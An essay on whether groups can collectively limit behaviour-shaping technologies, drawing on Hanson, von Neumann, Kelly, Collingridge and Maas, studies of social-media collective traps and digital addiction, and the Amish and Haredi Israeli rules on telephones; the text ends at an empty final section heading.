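# Can people collectively control technologies that shape their behaviour?

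## The question and the two main answers to it

A behaviour-shaping technology is one whose spread changes the habits, wishes or life plans of its users. The contraceptive pill let women choose when to have children, and many rearranged their education and marriages around that choice. Smartphones changed what people do while they wait. Cigarettes, slot machines and social media also fit the definition, but a stronger grade of steel does not.

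No electorate ever voted on whether to adopt the smartphone or the contraceptive pill. Regulators checked whether the pill was safe and effective, but assessing its effect on marriage or family size was not their job. Smartphones went on sale without even that kind of review. The question is whether anyone could have held such a vote and enforced the result, or whether such technologies spread regardless of what most people would choose.

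Collective control is a group's ability to decide together how far its members use a technology, and to ensure that they follow the decision. A person who deletes an app from her phone exercises self-control rather than collective control, because she decides only for herself. A ruler's control over subjects is also different. The Tokugawa shoguns limited firearms in Japan for generations, but the Japanese who went without guns had no say in the decision. A law passed by an elected parliament falls between a ruler's control and collective control, and is closer to collective control the more say its subjects had in it.

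To limit a technology, a group must notice the harm, want a limit, act together, enforce the limit and keep it. The harm may come so slowly, or be so mixed up with other changes, that nobody traces it to its cause. People may see the effects and like them. Use that they still approve of after reflection is called endorsed use. People may also be in a collective trap, where most would prefer that nobody used a product but each keeps using it because the others do. Enforcement can fail if there is no chokepoint, meaning a small number of producers, sellers or platforms that the technology must pass through and where officials can apply a rule. A limit that works may lose support because people who grow up under it never experience the harm it prevents.

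Of these, wanting a limit is unusual when the technology shapes behaviour, because the product has helped to form the wishes people use to judge it.

### The sceptical answer

When the economist Robin Hanson gave talks about *The Age of Em*, his book on a future economy of emulated human minds, listeners told him that such a future could not happen because most people, if asked, would reject it. In *No One Rules The World*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that they were treating social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. People mostly act locally, for local ends, and the sum of those actions can be something that most of them dislike. When he asked how the majority would get its way, the most common answer was revolution. But revolutions are rare, many fail, and some succeed without achieving what the revolutionaries wanted. Coordination otherwise runs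 through large organisations, which he describes as often weak, random, expensive and out of control. He thought new technology was an especially clear case, because mostly no one has directed its development, and it has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough.

Hanson also had a guess at why his listeners expected better of the future than of the present. People think about distant things abstractly, with their values to the fore and the practical obstacles out of sight, so that a choice about the far future looks simple in a way that no choice about next year does. (He has since carried the worry over from technology to norms, under the name of cultural drift, a change in a society's shared norms that the failure of badly adapted cultures no longer corrects.)

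The post's argument is based on how organisations behave, with no count of cases. Its claim is also mainly about when technologies appear. A group might fail to stop a technology from being invented somewhere in the world and still decide how much of it to have at home.

The mathematician John von Neumann made an older version of the argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine about nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate. He dismissed banning particular technologies as a "pseudosolution", and gave several reasons in a passage that Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints. He argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that permanently blocking one would eventually mean blocking them all. Useful and harmful techniques are also too close together to separate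 "the lions from the lambs", and governments that tried to keep secret military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. Because harmful techniques have military uses, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. A ban would therefore have to hold worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already solved its international problems.

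Von Neumann thought the most important reason was cultural. Forbidding invention went against the whole outlook of industrial civilisation, and he could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters they feared had already happened. Even the recent wars had not disillusioned them enough to accept one.

Von Neumann may have undervalued a lead of half a decade. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that if AI is about to transform society, several years in which good technologies run ahead of bad ones could be quite valuable. A larger difficulty in applying his argument here is that von Neumann was arguing against prohibiting invention and development, and parents who want fewer phones in bedrooms at night do not need to un-invent the phone. His point about lions and lambs does carry over in a changed form, since the phone that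 keeps a teenager awake is also the one she uses to call home, and a rule has to separate the two uses. In *Can we survive technology?*, he concluded that people could still protect themselves through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly searched the historical record, which neither of the other two writers did. He looked for every large-scale ban of the last thousand years, meaning an official injunction against a specific technology at the level of a nation, culture or religious group. He found about 40, which he thought very few. He argues that societies adopt technologies by default and seldom refuse them. A handful of bans lasted for centuries, including Ming China's on ocean-going exploration ships and one on silk reeling in Italy, but these began when technology itself took centuries to change. Later bans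 were shorter, and a technology that one country bans keeps thriving in another. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements", he writes, and he thinks they are most hopeless when people want to eliminate a technology they consider subversive or morally wrong.

Kelly's evidence is weaker than it looks. His chart plots the length of each ban against the year it began, and includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began fifty years before he drew the chart therefore appears only if it lasted less than fifty years. This would make bans seem to get shorter towards the present even if they had tended to last equally long throughout the past thousand years. The figure of 40 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many technologies a nation or a church seriously wished to ban. Forty would be a high rate out of sixty but a negligible one out of ten thousand.

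Kelly's definition also leaves out most measures short of a ban, such as taxes, age limits and licences. He grants that it is much harder to judge whether bans worked while they lasted, and that some groups, such as the Amish, find delaying a technology useful enough.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why limits tend to come late. According to Croy's summary in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harm exists or is coming and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the leaded petrol or the changes in social life.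 Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then altering the car meant altering many other things that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. It makes a technology slow and expensive to control by the time people know enough about its effects.

Of the five steps, an early attempt to control a technology fails at noticing the harm. A late attempt fails at acting together or at enforcement, because firms and users now have a stake in the product. A behaviour-shaping technology becomes entrenched in another way too, because after twenty years it has changed the wishes of the people who would have to vote for a limit, as well as the roads and factories around them.

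How disabling the dilemma is depends on the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that some forty years of experience with regulation refute the extreme version. Industrial democracies have reduced many environmental and safety risks, typically by letting a technology spread and cleaning it up afterwards, as they did with car exhaust. They succeeded mostly where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, because a new factory still emits known chemicals that obey known laws. According to the article, the risks that remain difficult and contentious include those that depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation in their behaviour, social life or politics. Technologies that shape behaviour pose such risks almost by definition. Their effects can be hard to notice when they are slow and scattered, whereas some people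 hope that superintelligence, an AI system far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be visible to everyone.

Collingridge wrote to widen public control over technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his ways round it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones and, above all, choosing paths that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend on guarding against air pollution.

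Croy's own answer is that prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could predict a good deal about electric cars because they had experience of petrol cars. By the same reasoning, a country that has had television and smartphones can predict something about the next screen-based technology.

### The record of restraint

The opposing answer is that societies hold technologies back more often than people notice. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, looked for precedents to learn whether the world could hold back advanced AI if it had to. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists many. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller,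 which would have had some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early form of internet. Maas argues that people underrate how common such decisions are because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that exist.

Maas has said his working list contains about 160 candidate cases. He calls his ratings of the strength of the restraint subjective, and *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, a second version of the essay, describes the work as an initial primer in which many cases need further analysis. Kelly says the shoguns' gun ban lasted a century and Maas says 250 years, which by itself suggests that more analysis is needed.

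In some of the cases, nobody decided to hold back. According to Maas, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733 because nobody had thought of it. Other technologies may not have worked well enough. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the petrol car's more masculine image and its appeal for touring, but the short range of the batteries of the time would explain much of that decline without a cultural explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of their cost as well as fear of accidents.

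Maas concedes that in some cases the people in charge dropped a technology because they thought it unviable, too expensive or redundant. He adds that this explanation can seem true in hindsight when it isn't, because a cancelled project easily looks like one that never had a chance. He is right, but this means readers cannot tell from the list how many of the 160 cases are restraint in the full sense.

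AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, tried to exclude technologies that had little to offer anyway. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching existing writing, then picks a promising one to study. This method can show that restraint happens but not how often, because the group doesn't choose cases at random and leaves out those where restraint failed.

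*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, written by Rick Korzekwa for AI Impacts in 2023, summarises three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. The first concerns nuclear power, which Italy banned and the United States regulated so heavily that building a plant came to cost ten times as much. The second concerns geoengineering by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. The third concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, but the first covid trial of this kind came only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics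 boards lean towards refusing these trials because they take the blame if one goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

These cases are better evidence than Maas's list, because the technologies had large and plausible benefits and the obstacles are on record. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether those who held back stood to gain from going ahead. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have, and if not, they had little temptation to resist. The geoengineering case also shows that a limit can depend on only a few people. For decades a taboo kept most climate scientists off the subject. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

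In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger concludes that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on, though this takes a concerted effort that most technologies never face. Most of his evidence is for pauses of about fifty years, which Kelly would call postponements. On that point the two sides disagree less about history than about what counts as success. A fifty-year delay differs little from a ban for someone whose schooling, marriage and working life fall within it.

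The larger problem is that hardly any of these technologies change what their users want. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds a list of plausible cases that nobody has yet investigated, including airships, fracking, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and various weapons. Only its entries on recreational drugs and dietary rules clearly involve people's daily wants. Von Neumann's examples on the sceptical side have the same problem, and Kelly's forty bans include televisions alongside crossbows and land mines.

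Many of the cases of restraint also stopped a technology before anyone had used it or been harmed by it. Cancelling a bomb that is still being designed mainly disappoints the laboratory and ministry developing it. Restriction after harm, a limit that comes once a technology is in use and people blame it for damage, has to overcome resistance from people who have built their lives or businesses around the technology. Nuclear power is a partial exception, since Italy's 1987 vote followed the Chernobyl accident and Germany's 2011 decision to close its plants followed Fukushima. But a household that gets its electricity from gas instead of uranium still wants what it wanted before and gives up no habit, whereas a smoker or phone owner has to give one up.

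## Why people keep using what they would rather nobody used

An example with invented numbers shows how a collective trap keeps people on a social media platform. Suppose the pupils at a school use the platform to talk to one another. Each pupil on it loses 5 overall, because the lost sleep and time outweigh what she enjoys there. A pupil who is off it keeps her sleep but misses what the others are doing, and her loss is 10 times the share of the other pupils who are on it.

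| Share of other pupils on the platform | Her loss if she is on it | Her loss if she is off it | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | Off |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | On |
| All | 5 | 10 | On |

Each pupil does better on the platform when more than half of the pupils use it, and better off it when fewer than half do. When everyone is on, a pupil who leaves loses 10 instead of 5, so nobody leaves. When nobody is on, a pupil who joins loses 5 instead of nothing, so nobody joins. Both outcomes are stable against small departures. If everyone is on and a fifth of the pupils quit together, each of them loses about 8 and does better to return. If three fifths quit together, each loses about 4, and the rest do better to follow them.

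Every pupil would prefer that nobody used the platform, but none can bring that about alone. A limit that binds everyone can therefore be in the interest of people who would never leave by themselves. A pupil can vote for a ban and still use the platform without contradicting herself, because her vote is about what everybody does. For the same reason, heavy use of a product is poor evidence that its users are glad it exists.

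In this example the school could even lift the limit after a while, since nobody would want to be the first to return. That changes if a few people would enjoy having the platform to themselves. Suppose a pupil gains 2 from being the only one on it, and this gain shrinks steadily as others join, becoming a loss of 5 when everyone is there. She is then better off on the platform whatever the others do, although all the pupils still prefer an empty platform to a full one. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The school would have to keep the limit in force, because pupils would drift back as soon as it was lifted.

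### What students would pay to quit together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), the economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap among American college students. In summer 2023 they ran online experiments with 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and with 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users.

They first asked how much each user would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They offered a sum, raised it if she refused and lowered it if she accepted, until they had narrowed her price to a range of $20. A computer would then draw the real offer, and a student selected for the study would receive that amount if it was above her price. Exaggerating her price could not raise the payment and might lose her an offer worth taking, so she did best to answer honestly.

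The researchers then described a shutdown across her university, which would go ahead if they recruited two thirds of its students. They asked for her price again, this time telling her to assume that they had also offered the other participants money to quit. Finally, they told her that one student, picked at random, would decide for everybody whether to leave things as they were or deactivate every participant's account, including her own, for four weeks. If she chose the shutdown, they offered her money to leave things as they were, and used the amount she turned down to measure how much she valued the shutdown.

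| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required to quit when others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on her own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Staying off the platforms did not protect students either, as 83% of those not on TikTok would have paid for its users to quit. Students who answered the same questions about navigation apps mostly wanted to keep them, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain these results.

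Users disagree a good deal, which the averages do not show. The median Instagram user would have required $10 to accept the shutdown, so a binding limit would deprive many users of something they value. Unlike the pupils in the worked example, real students have different tastes.

The researchers also asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 57% of all respondents preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram, compared with 5% for navigation apps. Among users, the shares were 33% for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. Of the users who held this preference, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when they explained in their own words why they stayed.

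The shutdown never took place, because the researchers did not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. They concede that their instructions, which made a shutdown sound likely, came close to deception. Instagram respondents put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform. Each student also had only a small chance of being the one who decided.

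The offer covered one campus for four weeks, and friends elsewhere kept their accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that students would value a complete shutdown even more, because a partial one leaves some of the pressure in place. But losing a platform permanently could also deprive people of things they can do without for a month. The TikTok answers suggest this, since 60% of users would pay for a month without the app on campus but only 33% would prefer a world without it.

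Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may be unusually tired of social media. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% still preferred a world without the platform. A large minority of these students, and perhaps a majority, therefore seem to be caught in the trap. The students were all adults, so the amounts are weak evidence about schoolchildren.

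The second row of the table is relevant to how long a limit would have to last. Even when everyone else was also offered a deal to quit, the average user still wanted nearly $40 to leave, which suggests that she would have liked to be one of the few remaining. That resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma more than the first version of the example, and the researchers warn that helping people to quit together might not be enough. But the evidence is indirect, because the rest of the world would still have been on TikTok, so no student had to say what it would be worth to her if it were empty.

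Similar pressures may operate outside social media. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 500 Americans and found that 44% of those who had bought luxury brands would prefer a world without them. Of the iPhone owners, 91% would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. The questions were hypothetical, and no money depended on the answers.

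### When the problem is self-control

A person can also use a product more than she wants for reasons unrelated to other people. Someone who means to watch one video at bedtime but watches twenty would have this problem even if none of her friends owned a phone. Her choice in the moment differs from the one she would have made in advance.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a randomised experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, covering six platforms. One of the two interventions temporarily paid people to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that people use social media partly out of habit.

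The other intervention let people set limits on their own future screen time, and it reduced use substantially. People who trust their later choices have no reason to restrict them, so this suggests that some participants did not trust theirs. The economists also found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so a voluntary tool will miss some of the people who need it.

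The policy brief *Digital addiction* attributes about one third of social media use to digital addiction. The figure comes from fitting an economic model to the study's results, because nobody can directly observe how much people would use their phones with perfect self-control. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants reported losing less sleep and using their phones less often to procrastinate or escape anxiety.

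People may not endorse the other two thirds of their use either. A student in a collective trap may spend as long on Instagram as she planned to and still wish nobody used it. A measure of self-control counts her use as intended.

Many people probably have both problems. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users to rank three outcomes, 35% on TikTok and 30% on Instagram ranked quitting alone first. That is the worst outcome in the worked example, but these students preferred it and could have had it at any time by deleting the app. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, about a third on TikTok but only about a tenth on Instagram gave addiction as a reason for staying. Reluctant users seem more likely to stay on TikTok out of habit and on Instagram because of their friends.

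Social pressure is the most likely reason students demanded money to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit, because poor self-control cannot explain the switch by itself. The question about quitting alone could not record that someone would pay to quit, so it may have overstated what the platforms were worth to such people. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assuming that every user who required no payment would have paid $210. The average price of quitting alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

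The two problems call for different remedies. A person with poor self-control needs a limit that she sets in advance and cannot easily undo, and she can set it without anyone else's agreement. A rule for everyone might help her too, but it would also restrict people who manage their use well. Someone in a collective trap needs a limit that covers enough of the others at the same time, because a private timer would make her the only one missing from the conversation. Someone with both problems will find it easier to put her phone away at ten if the group chat also stops at ten.

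A tax on use can help users escape the trap, but in the worked example it has to be large. A tax of 2 raises a pupil's loss from being on the platform to 7, which is still less than the 10 that a pupil loses by leaving while everyone else stays. Everyone would therefore stay and pay the tax. Only a tax above 5 would empty the platform. Because real users differ, a smaller tax could persuade the least enthusiastic to leave and so reduce the pressure on the rest. Bursztyn and colleagues argue for a modest tax on these grounds, but they add that a tax could harm those who stay, since they would have fewer people to interact with.

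### Why a single firm does not hold back

Producers face a related problem. Suppose a video platform stops playing the next clip automatically, and its users spend twenty minutes less on it each day. If they spend those minutes on a rival platform, the first platform loses advertising revenue and its users gain little. A manager who would prefer a less absorbing product therefore has a reason to wait until rivals change theirs.

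Rivalry between social media platforms has decided a court case. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that Meta's Facebook and Instagram belong to a separate market for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 the court ruled that TikTok and YouTube are reasonable substitutes for them, because the evidence showed users switching. The commission filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

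People also move to rivals more readily when others move with them. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 900 young users in January 2025, days before a law was due to ban TikTok in the United States. Respondents said how much they would need to be paid to give up another app for four weeks, both if TikTok were banned for everyone and if they alone gave it up. The share who valued Instagram more under the ban was 25 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. The gap was about 16 points for both YouTube and Snapchat. Respondents expected friends and video-makers to move as well, which would make the remaining apps more attractive.

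The same researchers examined a joint limit that students actually adopted. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, almost 11% of the total, agreed to keep Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day for two weeks, and uploaded screenshots to prove it. For every ten minutes they cut from the two platforms, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who quit alone put the shift at 0.9 to 4.1 minutes. The study had no control group, so something else in those two weeks, such as the university timetable, may explain part of the increase. Two of the researchers, Bursztyn and Gentzkow, hold shares in NOMO, a company that organises joint breaks from social media and supplied data for the study, though this gives them little reason to exaggerate how much of the saved time went to other apps.

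Rivalry explains why a firm does not hold back on its own, but firms would not necessarily welcome a rule for all of them. Every pupil in the worked example gains from a joint limit, whereas firms could all lose advertising revenue if every platform became less absorbing and people spent the extra time asleep. Firms would gain from a common rule mainly where they spend heavily on features that only win users back from one another. In other cases, they have good commercial reasons to oppose a limit that their users want.

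Firms can also gain users by making it worse to stay away. In the worked example, raising a non-user's greatest possible loss from 10 to 20 lowers the tipping point from one half to one quarter, even though the platform is no more pleasant to use. Bursztyn and colleagues note that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Apple shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, so iPhone owners can see who is outside the group.

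In the same example, reducing what non-users lose could solve the problem without a ban. If that loss never exceeded 4, every pupil would be better off leaving the platform, even if all the others stayed. Opening comments to non-users or having the school send its notices by email would reduce the loss. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend that regulators look closely at features whose main effect is to penalise non-users, and consider changing the default settings for notifications. They doubt that breaking up the large platforms would by itself make it easier for users to leave.

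### Pledges among parents

Parents who want to delay a child's first smartphone face the same problem as the pupils, a few years earlier. The American campaign Wait Until 8th asks them to promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age fourteen. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the child's grade at school have signed, so the first parents to sign don't risk their child being the only one without a smartphone.

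In a school year of 100 children, ten signatures are far fewer than the worked example requires. About 90% of the other children would still have phones, so a child without one would lose about 9. But children care more about their friends than about the whole year. If only a child's ten closest friends matter to her, and six of them also wait, she loses 4 without a phone and 5 with one. Ten families who know each other may therefore achieve more than forty scattered across the year.

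Delaying is also easier than quitting. Few children have a smartphone when they start school, so the class begins close to the outcome everyone in the example prefers, and parents only have to keep it there. But some families have good reasons to buy a phone early, such as a long journey to school or parents who live apart, and each phone makes it a little harder for the remaining children to go without. Bursztyn and colleagues describe platforms as growing in the same way. The first users join because they benefit, and an increasing share of later users join because of the pressure.

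Counting signatures is not enough to tell whether a pledge works, since the families who sign may be the ones who would have waited anyway. A fair test would compare the age at which children got phones in schools that were offered a pledge and in similar schools that were not. The Chicago students spent most of the time they saved on other social apps, which is a warning against narrow pledges, although they were adults and kept to their limit for only two weeks. A smartphone pledge covers every app on the device, but children can still use the family tablet or an older brother's phone.

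A pledge also has no central point of enforcement. Platforms can apply an age limit and teachers can enforce a school phone ban, but parents have to keep a pledge themselves, at home, for several years, with a child who knows which classmates already have phones.

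## How the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews decide what to use

Amish congregations hold regular meetings to review their rules on technology and penalize members who break them, whereas families who sign a smartphone pledge have neither regular reviews nor penalties. The Amish are a Protestant group in North America who travel by horse and buggy and adopt new technology selectively. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), there were about 421,200 of them in June 2026, in 3,285 church districts. A district is a congregation of 20 to 40 households, and no central body decides for it which technologies to allow.

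### The church district and its rules

Each Amish district has an Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of usually unwritten rules on matters such as dress, machinery and leisure. Members promise at baptism to obey these rules, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. Old Order Amish rules forbid owning a car, a television or a personal computer, taking electricity from the public grid, and attending high school.

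The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes how an Amish district governs itself. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon lead it. All four are men, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for the district, but he controls the agenda and can delay a change or quietly ignore one that is already under way.

A new device usually enters an Amish district when somebody starts using it. Leaders may tolerate it for a time while members discuss it and see how it affects their own district or a neighbouring one. Twice a year, two weeks before communion, the members meet to review the Ordnung. An Amish man quoted in Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?* says that the bishop goes through it from memory, with help from the deacon and ministers. The members must then agree to it. According to Amish America's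 *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, communion cannot take place until the congregation is united, so a narrow majority cannot settle a serious dispute. The district may accept the device, refuse it or allow it on conditions, and people who have gone too far may have to give it up.

Members judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. Nolt finds that their greatest fear is that it will make people independent of one another. An Amish man, for example, may pay a neighbour to drive him somewhere but may not own a car, because a passenger still depends on somebody else. Rules are strictest in schools and homes and looser in barns, workshops and distant building sites.

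The same standard can lead the Amish to accept a machine. According to CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, they allow compressed-air sanders because carpenters who could not compete without them would have to work for outsiders, away from the community. The Amish also consider what a device might lead to. They are wary of inverters, which supply household current, because the same current could power a television, according to the Peaceful Societies website's summary of a study by the social researcher Jameson Wetmore.

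If an Amish church member uses a forbidden device, the ministers visit and ask him to "put away" the device. If he keeps refusing, the bishop may excommunicate him, and other members then shun him. He can return by confessing, usually after six weeks.

### The telephone

After important Bell patents expired in 1893, small telephone companies spread through the American countryside. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, local promoters founded fourteen companies between 1898 and 1912, according to Umble (2003) in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*. Some farmers ran their own wires from fence post to fence post. Four to six neighbours shared each line, so they could listen to one another's calls.

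Some Amish families had a phone at home before the church ruled on telephones. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reprints an Amish man's account of a quarrel in about 1910. Two women were talking on the phone about a third, who was listening on the line. The dispute came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some families gave theirs up, but others refused and joined a breakaway group.

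The church lost a fifth of its members in the split. The telephone was not the only cause. The Amish man supposed there were other issues, and the breakaway group puts more weight on a dispute over shunning. Besides gossip, the Amish objected to the telephone because their life depended on visiting, and a call lacked the dress, gestures and silences of a conversation in someone's kitchen.

The Amish still found telephones useful, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. They could use a booth in an emergency, but it did not ring during supper, and anyone who wanted a long chat had to walk to it. Business owners later moved their phones closer to their workshops. Even so, Nolt found advertisements asking customers to call between 6:30 and 7:00 in the morning, when the owner would be by an outdoor phone.

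According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, the Ordnung in Lancaster has banned phones in the home since 1910. The ban has lasted more than a century, so it is an exception to Kevin Kelly's claim that later bans have been short.

The Old Order Mennonites, a closely related group in the same county, made a different decision. In 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own shares in telephone companies. Two years later the most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split, and Martin let ordinary members have phones but forbade clergy to have them. Mennonites in Ontario allowed phones only for businesses. These groups had similar beliefs and encountered the telephone at about the same time, so if it had spread regardless of what anyone decided, they should all have ended up with it at home. The different results are good evidence that their decisions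 affected how they used it.

### Phones that fit in a pocket

Mobile phones reached the Amish in the early 1990s through building contractors working on new estates that had no landlines yet. Many people saw them as another kind of business phone, which most districts already permitted. Then manufacturers added cameras, text messages and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Members could now carry the internet, which was already taboo, into the house unseen.

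In 2014 parents in the Lancaster settlement asked an Amish businessman to speak to their teenagers about this. He argued that nobody consistently makes good choices alone, so people need the community's judgement. Nolt similarly explains that smartphones are difficult because nobody else can discuss a choice made privately on a small screen.

One Amish response to mobile phones was to build a phone that was hard to hide. Ems describes this "black-box phone" in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, drawing on three years of research among the Amish that began in 2012. About a hundred building crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones. The black-box phone was an ordinary handset attached to a box that connected it to the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter.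 The crew shared it and carried it in a plywood case. It could not send texts or reach the internet, and everyone nearby could hear the conversation. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had accepted a similar device, and members there who had owned mobile phones had got rid of them.

Other districts have had less success. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules, and one minister she knew had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She argues that such people are adapting tools to their work while respecting shared values. In Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of her book, the historian David Weaver-Zercher finds this too generous. He compares it to saying that his son respects his values because the son breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. He says many ministers preach against mobile phones but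 do little to stop members from using them unless someone forces them to.

It is hard to tell how common this is, because Ems interviewed only about 30 leading members, many of whom ran businesses. Practice also varies widely. The Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York refuse to speak into a landline, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them, whereas mobile phones have been common for years around Shipshewana, Indiana. The procedure has worked much better for cars and wall telephones, which neighbours can see, than for smartphones.

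### The kosher phone

Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) rabbis in Israel gave approved phones distinctive numbers, so others could tell who used one. The rabbis had at first banned the internet completely, then allowed filtered access on home computers as more people needed it for work. They refused to make the same concession for smartphones, according to The Times of Israel's *'Kosher' phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. They set up the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which worked with Israel's three major mobile operators to create a "kosher" phone without messaging, video, radio or internet.

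The operators reserved a range of numbers for these phones. Anyone who receives a call can see whether the caller's phone is under rabbinical supervision, as The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* notes. In *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann describe this as a system of surveillance, because leaders can identify members with unauthorised phones by tracking their numbers.

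Schools penalise families for using unapproved phones. According to Babli's *הסכם מפתיע* ("A surprising agreement"), a Hebrew report from September 2026, Haredi schools and seminaries approved only phones with the committee's stamp. The Brighter Side of News' *What are 'Kosher' phones and what do new reforms in Israel mean* reports that schools also had to reject children whose parents owned other phones. Where schools apply such a rule, a family may lose a school place if it has a smartphone, which reverses the pressure that keeps people in a collective trap.

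This system depends on the state as well as the rabbis. In April 2021 a court ordered the dissolution of the association behind the committee, after an audit had raised suspicions that it took unreported money from operators. The communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, then planned to let adults keep their kosher numbers when they switched to smartphones, so a kosher number would no longer have shown that its owner used a kosher phone. Black (2022), in *Haredi Society and the Internet*, reports that Haredi leaders called the plan a worse threat than the Holocaust. The High Court delayed the plan in August 2022. According to Babli, the three main Haredi rabbinical councils later agreed on a rebuilt committee, and a new law cancelled Hendel's reform and stopped people from taking their numbers out of the kosher range.

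However, a number identifies only a phone line, and its owner may have a second phone. In August 2026 Isaac Amit, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, remarked that a large share of Haredim were said to carry both a kosher phone and a smartphone, according to i24NEWS's *غضب حريدي من تصريحات رئيس المحكمة العليا بشأن "الهواتف الحلال"*, an Arabic report on the angry reaction. He was repeating a common belief, without a figure, at a hearing about radio stations, so his remark is weak evidence of how many people evade the rule.

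The filters can also fail. According to The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK*, students at a leading religious college in Jerusalem received specially approved phones in 2026 with a loophole that reportedly let them install almost any app.

### Control by the members or over them

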